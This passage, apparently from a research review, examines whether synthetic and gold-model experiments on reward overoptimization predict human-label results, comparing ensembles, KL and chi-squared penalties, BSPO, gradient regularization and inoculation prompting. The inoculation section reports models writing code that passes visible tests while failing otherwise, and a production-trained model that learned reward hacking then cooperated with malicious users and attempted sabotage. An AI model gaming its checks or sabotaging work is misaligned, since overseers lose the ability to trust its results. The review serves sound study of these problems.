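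After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues tried to reduce noise in the labels by keeping only the pairs on which raters agreed. This lowered the walking score to 0.56, compared with 0.87 for randomly chosen pairs. The standing score also fell, while the running score rose slightly. Consistent labels were therefore not always the most useful, perhaps because the filter removed informative pairs along with the mistakes.

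Later work on control tasks is similarly mixed. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowd labels for 30 tasks and found that training on them was competitive with training on hand-designed rewards. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method with both human and programmed labels on seven datasets. On five of them, the scores differed by less than four points. On the other two, which involve a walking figure, scores fell from 66.3 with programmed labels to 59.4 with human labels, and from 108.1 to 90.8. A synthetic result can evidently carry over on most tasks but mislead on others.

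### How well synthetic feedback predicted the human results

The two studies support some of the five kinds of prediction better than others.

| Prediction | Dubois and colleagues | Metcalf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Correct for PPO and best-of-n; unclear for expert iteration; missed the harm from Binary FeedME | Learning occurred with both kinds of label |
| Rank | Same order for four methods, none of them a mitigation | Not tested, since there was one training method |
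| Size | Close for PPO, but up to six points too favourable for the others | Close at first, then as much as 0.35 too high |
| Peak | Reproduced after tuning the label noise; absent with one GPT-4 prompt | The early match did not predict the later gap |
| Cost | Computing needs carry over; no test of quality lost to a mitigation | No test of a mitigation's cost |

A method may need different settings even when its rank carries over. Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL coefficient of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the scale of the reward models' scores, since the same penalty has less effect when the rewards are larger. A developer who copied the simulated setting for human labels could still end up with far too weak a penalty and blame the method for the result.

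Metcalf and colleagues conclude in their abstract that synthetic labels are good enough for developing methods and testing their components. That goes further than their experiment, which compared label sources for a single method. A component could help with synthetic labels but not with human ones, even if the complete method performed similarly with both for the first 190,000 steps.

### Newer and larger models

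AlpacaFarm's human comparison used one 7-billion-parameter starting model, simple single-turn instructions and a GPT-4 version from March 2023. Its simulated raters were much more capable than the policies they judged, and Dubois and colleagues warn that developers of state-of-the-art models will not have such a rater. Newer raters may be more consistent, which could make them more accurate but more likely to hide overoptimization, as the GPT-4 prompt did.

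Human raters also have limits. When asked who made Berlin, the policy trained on human labels gave a long answer crediting "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor of Germany and never mayor of Berlin. The researchers could not tell whether training had improved accuracy. As policies become more capable, crowdworkers may miss more of the policies' mistakes, which would make human feedback a weaker measure of the true objective in such experiments.

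No direct replication of AlpacaFarm's comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though researchers have reused parts of AlpacaFarm. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used its data with labels from GPT-4 and a gold reward model as the judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policies under study. Ackermann and colleagues gave much the same reason for using a large gold model. However, a simulated rater's size alone does not ensure that it makes the same mistakes as people.

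Some of the data for a modern replication already exist. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, had Gemini 3 Flash label 155,577 pairs of answers that users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had already judged. They trained reward models on the labels and found that mixing human and synthetic labels worked better than using either alone when they learned how much weight to give each example. Researchers could train separate policies on the human and synthetic labels and ask people to judge both.

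The closest recent experiment varied the simulated user instead of the rater. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter assistants in conversations with simulated users and then tested them with 283 people. In one condition, the simulated user was a language model prompted to play the role, and in the other it was a model trained on messages from real people. Language models supplied the rewards in both conditions.

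Language-model judges preferred the assistants trained with role-played users to the initial assistant in 55% to 61% of comparisons, depending on how the role-play worked. In the study with people, the figure was 51%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Language models preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user in 68% of comparisons, and people preferred it in 58%. The automated test therefore identified the better simulator but showed larger gains than the study with people. The two tests used different conversations, so the change of judge may explain only part of the gap.

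## Mitigations tried in synthetic and more realistic settings

AlpacaFarm's human comparison tested no mitigations, so the evidence on them comes from separate papers. These papers differ in their models, optimizers and judges as well as in who labelled the data, so when two results disagree, it is hard to say why. The two most closely matched papers, both from 2023, study ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer and a rule combines their scores.

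### Three ways to combine scores

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same gold-labelled comparisons. The proxies started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initial values of their output layers and the order of the training data. The researchers tried three rules for combining the proxies' scores, R₁ to R₅.

The mean is the plain average. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores, so a single sceptical model can hold an answer's reward down. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

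reward = mean(R₁, …, R₅) − λ · variance(R₁, …, R₅).

The following invented example uses λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues under best-of-n.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

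One of the five models greatly overrates answer B, so the mean ranks B above A, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. All five models overrate answer C by about the same amount, so every rule ranks it first, although it is the worst of the three. C would still rank first if a hundred more models with the same error were added.

In the gold-model experiments, Coste and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They saw no decline in the gold score with either cautious rule, whether the labels were clean or had 25% of them reversed. The mean prevented a decline only with clean labels. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles finished about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones.

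Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also checked whether the disagreement penalty worked as intended. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. The penalty therefore kept the policy among answers on which the models agreed, although agreement alone isn't enough, as Answer C shows.

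### Ensembles trained on human choices

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on human data. Two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. In the third, the policy summarized news articles and earned reward for staying consistent with the source.

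The researchers pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then finetuned each version five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble: finetune ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model, as in the gold-model experiments, and pretrain ensembles, whose members each start from a different pretrained model.

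The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but they differed much more once optimization began. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of sixteen answers, their choices differed more than half the time. This was true at every size on both tasks with human comparisons.

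Variety among the reward models in an ensemble helped under best-of-n. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries chosen by the average single model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Ensembles that averaged their members' rewards did better, at 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues scored policies trained with reinforcement learning using a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. For some policies, this score fell while the reward they were training on rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with finetune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the members were the smallest models. When they instead used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting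 point. The T5 model probably shared some of the errors that the policies were exploiting. No people judged the outputs, so it is unknown whether PaLM 2 also missed some hacking.

In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them less to get wrong. Policies trained against individual ensemble members usually changed in similar ways, although only three of the five produced lists about as often as the policy trained against the whole ensemble.

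The lists are especially informative because raters didn't favour them in the training data. Three of the five ensemble members had apparently extrapolated in the same wrong direction despite separate pretraining, and combining them with the other two didn't correct the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members tend to give different scores near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all make the same error on answers far from anything in their data, and optimization pushes the policy towards those answers.

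### Which parts of the ensemble result carried over

Ensembles usually did better than single reward models with both kinds of label, so the direction of the effect carried over, but the claim that they eliminate overoptimization did not. The pretrain ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues used were more varied than those of Coste and colleagues, so a weaker form of the method can't explain the difference.

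The ranking of the scoring rules also changed. In the gold-model experiments, the mean was the weakest rule under noisy labels. With human comparisons, Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, so choosing the minimum based on the toy result would have led to slightly worse performance.

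Part of this reversal may come from the scale of the scores. Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, the zero point can differ between reward models and between prompts. Suppose one model gives two answers 5 and 6, and another gives them 1 and 0. The second model gives the lowest score for both answers, so the first model's scores have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero, but they still found the minimum inferior.

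The differences can't all be attributed to human labels. Coste and colleagues followed each policy during a single run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty until it had roughly converged, which gives more time for hacking. The policies, reward models and tasks also differed. Even with gold labels, ensembles don't always eliminate overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested ensembles of four against an 8-billion-parameter gold model and found that they remained vulnerable to it. The success Coste and colleagues reported therefore depended partly on their particular synthetic setup.

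Ensembles also take a lot of computing, and the versions that need less may lose what makes ensembles useful. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such versions: giving a single network several output layers, training small add-on modules for a shared network, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In one comparison, add-on modules worked better against reward hacking than separate output layers. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on add-on modules and weight averaging had covered only members with the same pretraining, while their own results favour members with different pretraining.

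### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out mathematically which errors an ensemble can remove. Suppose that each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. With J members, the error of the average has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the members' scores, is

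((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

The shared part of the error appears only in the first formula, so you can't detect it from disagreement among members. The table compares two hypothetical ensembles of five members each. In both, each member's error has a total variance of 1, so the members would look equally accurate if tested alone.

| Ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
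|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Varied members | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The similar ensemble has three times the error variance but less than a quarter of the disagreement, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the wrong ensemble.

Searching for high scores makes this difference matter more. Afrin and Shihab proved that, if errors are no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with variance v, the best of n answers overstates its quality by at most

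√(2v · log n)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. With sixteen answers, the limit is 2.2 for the similar ensemble and 1.2 for the varied one. The varied ensemble doesn't reach a limit of 2.2 until 4,096 answers. These are upper limits, so actual errors may be much smaller, but they show how shared errors restrict the amount of optimization that an ensemble can safely support.

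A developer can't determine the size of the shared error from the ensemble members' scores. If all five models score an answer 1.5, its true quality may be 1.5 with no error or 0.3 with a shared error of 1.2. Afrin and Shihab prove that this limit holds in general, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality. Gold-model experiments provide that measure automatically, which makes it easy to overlook how much a real test would need.

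A stronger reward model can serve as the outside measure, but its own random errors then look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Comparing the ensemble with two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are unrelated, but that condition is hard to meet in practice. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics. On open-ended prompts, the kind that preference models usually score, the correlation was −0.21, so their rankings tended slightly in opposite directions.

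Using one such measure, Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four existing models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the members are equally accurate, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation could be lower because noise in the outside measure inflates this estimate.

They also tested ensembles on mathematics problems, where correctness can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and at least one was right for 37% of the problems. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected a correct solution for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the single model that had done best on separate problems. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules both reached 10.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result for averaging. Across all combinations,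 ensembles of five did 2.8 percentage points better than single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

Here too, ensembling helped and the choice of rule barely mattered. But this experiment used correctness instead of preference as the true objective, and far fewer samples than the gold-model experiments, so the cautious rules had less opportunity to show an advantage.

Afrin and Shihab hoped to turn such audits into a guarantee for a given ensemble. With 80 pairs of answers, the uncertainty was so large that the guarantee was useless, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs. Collecting that many human judgements would cost about as much as a full test of the mitigation.

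### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Coste and colleagues later found that, with a single reward model, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but substantially reduced performance. The two results are compatible, because Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed number of steps, and a penalty can improve a final score simply by leaving the policy nearer its peak.

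Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to question whether early stopping is always equivalent to a KL penalty. A policy that reaches a KL divergence of 20 nats partway through training isn't necessarily the best policy at that divergence, and longer training under a stronger penalty might find a better one. They therefore trained a separate policy to convergence for each penalty. They didn't compare those policies with early-stopped ones, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the two methods are equivalent. It does show that a better reward signal and a KL penalty can complement each other, since pretrain ensembles generally achieved a higher judged reward at the same KL divergence.

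The more basic problem is that the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, whereas a reward model is most reliable near its own training data, which can differ from what that policy produces. In the assistant task, people compared answers written by a 52-billion-parameter model, but the policy was a small version of PaLM 2. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers brought the policy closer to the data without guaranteeing that the two distributions matched. A strong penalty might then keep the policy from good answers that the reward model could score accurately, while allowing answers near the starting policy that it could not.

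Changing the human labels can also change how strong a penalty needs to be, as the tenfold difference between coefficients in AlpacaFarm suggests. The evidence therefore supports the modest prediction that a strong enough penalty will limit the damage, but it doesn't support copying a coefficient or a stopping distance from a toy experiment.

### Penalizing a different distance

A KL penalty hardly notices a policy that occasionally produces an answer with an enormous error, as the example of heavy-tailed errors showed. *Correlated Proxies* recommends replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

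χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)².

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes answers that the reference policy would almost never give. In the earlier example, three policies each gained 3 points from rare errors. As the errors became rarer, KL divergence fell from 0.18 to 0.0036 nats, but χ² divergence rose from about 400 to about 40,000.

The paper also proposes comparing policies by their occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions they encounter over time. A penalty on individual actions could miss differences in these distributions, just as two drivers may choose almost the same steering angle at each moment and still arrive on different roads. The method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a multiple of the square root of the χ² divergence between occupancy measures.

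A short calculation explains the square root. Measure the proxy and true rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy can then be written as

proxy = r · true + √(1 − r²) · error,

where the error has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy changes, the average of any quantity with a variance of 1 can move by at most √χ². If the proxy's average has risen by g, it follows that

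true gain ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

ORPO maximizes the part in the outer brackets, so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extended this approach. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, find the one under which the policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that case. The resulting guarantee is

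true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

It is tighter because part of the policy's change went into raising the proxy reward, and only the rest can do unseen harm.

Best-of-n is an example of how the guarantees behave. Its χ² divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no two answers tie. The table is for normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.7. If rewards are normally distributed, a proxy with this r ranks about 75% of random pairs correctly. The last column gives the expected true gain if the errors are normal and independent of quality.

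| Samples | Proxy gain | χ² | Gain guaranteed by the ORPO bound | Gain guaranteed by the newer bound | Expected gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −0.23 | −0.22 | 1.24 |

The newer bound guarantees more, especially with few samples, but both bounds turn negative at the same point, twelve samples, because each is positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²) · χ²). The newer bound therefore can't be used to show that a policy is an improvement when the older one can't.

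The last column shows that sixteen samples would bring a large true gain if the errors were random and harmless, yet neither bound rules out a loss. A developer who trusted the guarantees would stop at about four samples and could miss some of that gain. Whether that is wise depends on whether the reward model's errors are closer to the worst case or to random noise, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

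In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF, *Correlated Proxies* reports that penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than optimizing without them. Penalties based on χ² were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than those based on KL, and often achieved higher true reward. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments, along with higher average reward and lower variance across a wide range of correlations. Their method is designed to maximize worst-case return, so the higher average reward is more independent evidence for it.

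In these tests, the researchers could compute a true reward for every policy. A developer working with human preferences would first have to estimate r from people's ratings of ordinary answers. If raters miss the same flaws, the estimate will be too high and the penalty too weak. Neither set of results shows that people would prefer the outputs.

### Staying near the reward model's data

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) is designed to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. It adds a second output to the reward model, which learns to predict the next token in the answers used for preference training. During reinforcement learning, if this output gives a token written by the policy a probability below about 1 in 10,000, BSPO replaces the usual value of continuing from that point with the lowest possible value.

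The first check was whether unusual tokens mark the answers that a reward model misjudges. In one run of ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs without unusual tokens and 58.1% of pairs with them. The difference was about 9 and 16 percentage points in two more runs, so the signal is useful but not perfectly stable.

The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion. BSPO reached a higher gold reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, two kinds of ensemble and a method that holds the proxy reward near a chosen level. Its gold reward kept rising at distances where the gold reward of policies with a KL penalty had begun to fall. BSPO still did better when the researchers reversed 15% of the labels.

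BSPO comes with a proof that the policy improves steadily until it has the best reward-model score possible within the supported region. The proof does not cover the reward model's errors inside that region, and BSPO's developers acknowledge that a reward model may have learned the wrong preferences. BSPO would probably not penalise an answer that politely confirms a user's misconception, because such an answer uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. Gold-model tests are unusually favourable to BSPO because they preserve the train-test gap, which it addresses, and remove the intent-data gap, which it does not address.

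An appendix describes a further test as "non-synthetic". The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers, and used it to train three policies. GPT-4o then compared each policy with the starting model at two points in training, and the table shows how often the policy won.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with one reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
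| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO again came first, and it was the only method to improve between the two measurements. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 252 prompts, which would give each figure a standard error of about three points. BSPO's lead over the starting model is therefore fairly clear, but the decline of ordinary reinforcement learning, which the paper calls severe, could be due to chance. Two measurements are also too few to locate a peak, and the test did not include a KL penalty alone, which is the alternative most developers would consider.

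The label "non-synthetic" is misleading, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o judged the policies, with no human involved at either stage. The main experiment's gold model was also trained on UltraFeedback, so the appendix experiment removes the gold model, but the preferences still come from the same source. The appendix does show that BSPO's advantage does not depend on having a gold model that labels the data and judges the result. But the reward model may have learned to favor the kinds of responses GPT-4 rates highly, and GPT-4o, from the same developer, may rate them highly too.

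### Gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a different idea about where rewards are accurate. The gradient shows how quickly the expected reward changes as training adjusts the policy's weights. The paper argues that a reward model tends to be more accurate where the landscape is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights make little difference to the reward. Training therefore maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty on the gradient's size,

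J(θ) − λ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where θ stands for the weights and J for the expected reward. Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The researchers estimate them by comparing the gradient at two nearby settings of the weights.

The method was tested on three kinds of reward. With a learned preference reward, it achieved a higher win rate than a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge. With a rule that scores math answers, it kept the policy from focusing on the required format at the expense of the solution. With a language model grading math, it kept the policy from fooling the grader.

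Success on three different rewards is better evidence that the method generalizes than success on three tests of the same planted flaw, because a method tuned to one kind of error would probably fail on another. The preference experiment still depends on a language-model judge. If flat regions are safer because reward models extrapolate less erratically there, the method should have little effect on a bias that the raters themselves hold.

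### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from exploiting errors, whereas the mitigations above try to stop the policy from finding or exploiting them. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and they remove the instruction when they use the model. They hope the model will learn to cheat only when told to.

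Wichers and colleagues (2025) ran small fine-tuning experiments to test whether requesting an unwanted behaviour during training reduces it afterwards. In one, the training examples included programs written to pass the visible tests while failing on other inputs, and the researchers changed the prompts to request such programs. After training, the model wrote fewer of them when given ordinary requests, and it learned the useful parts of the task about as well as it did without the change. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards.

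MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested the technique in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models. They first told the model about possible hacks, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit flaws in the environments. It also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never encouraged, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

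Both the small experiments and the production experiment count as successes for inoculation prompting, but for different reasons. In the small experiments, models hacked less once the instruction was removed, while in the production experiment, hacking no longer spread into other misconduct. The production result is not evidence of higher true reward during training, because the policy continued to exploit the same flaws.

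In these cases, tests graded the code, not reward models trained on human preferences. Developers can often name a coding hack easily and write an instruction that permits it. With a preference model, they might permit padding and flattery, but they could not describe a bias they had not discovered. A general instruction to seek a high score might cover unknown biases, but the coding results do not show that it would.

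### Results by mitigation

| Mitigation | Synthetic or small-scale result | Most realistic test | Who judged that test | Predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Cautious rules eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n and reduced it under reinforcement learning | Reward models trained on human comparisons | A larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Direction held; the ranking of scoring rules and the absence of a peak did not |
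| KL penalty | Acted like early stopping; a strong penalty prevented decline at a cost | The same reward models, with a range of penalties | A larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Direction, in that hacking grew with distance; the best coefficient must be found again |
| χ² penalty | Higher true reward than training without it, and less sensitive to tuning than KL | RLHF, alongside simulated control tasks | A true reward chosen by the researchers | Direction held across tasks; untested with human judges |
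| BSPO | Highest gold reward of the methods compared | Reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings | GPT-4o | Direction and first place held; size and peak remain unclear |
| Gradient regularization | Avoided hacking of rule-based and model-graded mathematics rewards | RLHF with a learned preference reward | A GPT model | Direction, and rank against a KL penalty |
| Inoculation prompting | Less hacking after fine-tuning | Anthropic's production coding environments | Automated evaluations | Direction, but for wider misbehaviour instead of hacking itself |

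## Designing a test with a real reward model

None of the tests in that table had people both supply the training comparisons and judge the results. To run a test that does both, a researcher has to choose the data, the reward model and the comparisons before training anything. A poor choice can make a useless mitigation look effective or hide the benefit of a good one.

### Stating what would count as failure

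Suppose a researcher at a company has a promising toy result for a length penalty. A gold model preferred the penalized policy's answers to the control's in 56% of comparisons, and quality peaked at about 30 nats. Before the real test, she writes down which of the five predictions she is testing and what result would refute it.

| Prediction | Written statement | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The penalized policy wins at least 52% of comparisons with the control | The whole margin of error lies below 52% |
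| Rank | The penalty beats averaging five reward models | In a direct comparison, the whole margin of error lies below 50% |
| Size | The penalized policy wins 54% to 58% | The margin of error lies entirely outside this range |
| Peak | Quality peaks between 25 and 35 nats | Quality is clearly falling before 25 nats or still clearly rising after 35 |
| Cost | On questions that need long answers, the penalized policy wins at least 48% | The whole margin of error lies below 48% |

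The 52% in the first row is the smallest gain the company would find worthwhile. Without this threshold, she could call a tiny improvement a success. The margins matter because a result can refute one prediction and leave another open. If people prefer the penalized policy 51% of the time, plus or minus two points, the predicted size is wrong but the direction is still uncertain.

### Checking who chose the answers

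Many popular preference datasets contain choices made by language models instead of people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists who labelled nine general-purpose datasets, and *DPO Kernels* (2025) lists several more that people labelled. The table shows some of the main options.

| Dataset | Who chose the better answer | Drawback for this test |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators, three to five per pair | A filter removed pairs with strong disagreement |
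| Chatbot Arena votes | Users of a public comparison site | Little control over how carefully people vote |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The answers come from older, weaker models |
| AlpacaFarm human preferences | Crowdworkers | The answers come from a 7-billion-parameter model of 2023 |
| UltraFeedback and Nectar | GPT-4 | The reward model learns GPT-4's preferences |
| Skywork-Preference | A mixture of people and language models | The source of an error is hard to trace |

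Mixtures of preference datasets need particular care because they can combine human and AI labels. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), GPT-4 labelled about 45% of the roughly 796,000 comparisons in the RLHFlow mixture, about 34% come from human annotators or Reddit users, and the rest are reasoning problems. A researcher who trained on the whole mixture could not tell whether a bias came from people or from GPT-4.

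A dataset's name doesn't always show whether people or a model labeled the data, either. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) took many of its prompts from UltraFeedback but had people rank the answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) did the reverse with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and used an existing reward model to relabel its pairs. Annotators may also see a model's ranking before they give their own. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes showing annotators a ranking from the latest reward models as initial guidance. This saves time, but the annotators may leave the reward models' mistakes uncorrected.

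HelpSteer3-Preference is a good choice for a first test. It has 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators, who were allowed to search the internet but not use language models, rated how much better one response in each pair was than the other, from "slightly better" to "much better", and wrote a short justification.

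Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The resulting labels were very consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Inconsistent labels contributed to overoptimization in AlpacaFarm, so a reward model trained on filtered data may be harder to hack than one trained on ordinary human choices. Repeating the test with Arena votes would show whether the mitigation also works with less consistent raters.

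Using several raters per pair changes the noise even without a filter. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. The survey of datasets in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) separates those with one human label per pair from those that use a majority vote.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The obvious way to choose a reward model is to take the one that most often predicts human choices on new pairs. If its errors were purely random, this would work. Suppose again that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and let f be the fraction of proxy gain that is real. Then

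accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π.

An accuracy of 70% would mean that about 35% of the gain is real, and 80% would mean about 65%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived this relationship in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* as an integral, solved it numerically, and tested whether reward models follow it.

They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they compared the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy with the amount gained by optimizing the gold model itself:

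(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold model − starting gold reward).

A value of 1 means using the proxy caused no loss, and a negative value means it made the policy worse than before. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to produce better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce very different results. Some combinations were far from the theoretical curve. With one gold model, the gold score barely fell under heavy optimization, and with another it fell for almost every proxy.

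These ten models differed only in the number of random label errors in their training data. Real reward models also differ in their data, base models and systematic biases, so accuracy could be a worse guide to them. Two other studies tested existing reward models.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose the best of sixteen answers from the same policy. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. They measured quality mainly with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the correlation provides little evidence about human preference.

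They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, scored 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on two datasets | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Tulu data | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Tulu data with a high learning rate for three epochs | 49.8 | 60.2 |
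| Llama-based, trained on two datasets | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tulu-based, trained on Skywork data only | 66.7 | 57.0 |

Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage, had been trained on similar prompts and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. Among them, benchmark score and PPO result had a correlation of about −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship. The highest-scoring reward model overall, which was based on Llama, barely improved the policy under PPO, although it selected the best responses in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues attribute this difference to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model.

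For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. This is sensible for judging how good a policy each reward model can produce, but it hides what happens after that checkpoint. Two reward models whose policies both peaked at 60 would look equal, even if one policy then collapsed and the other stayed at 60.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models by having people judge the policies trained with them. They used each reward model to score sixteen answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, then used direct preference optimization to train the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another of the sixteen. Users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Of the measures the researchers tried, accuracy on human choices best predicted the policies' results. Their measures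 reached a correlation of 0.77 with those results, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

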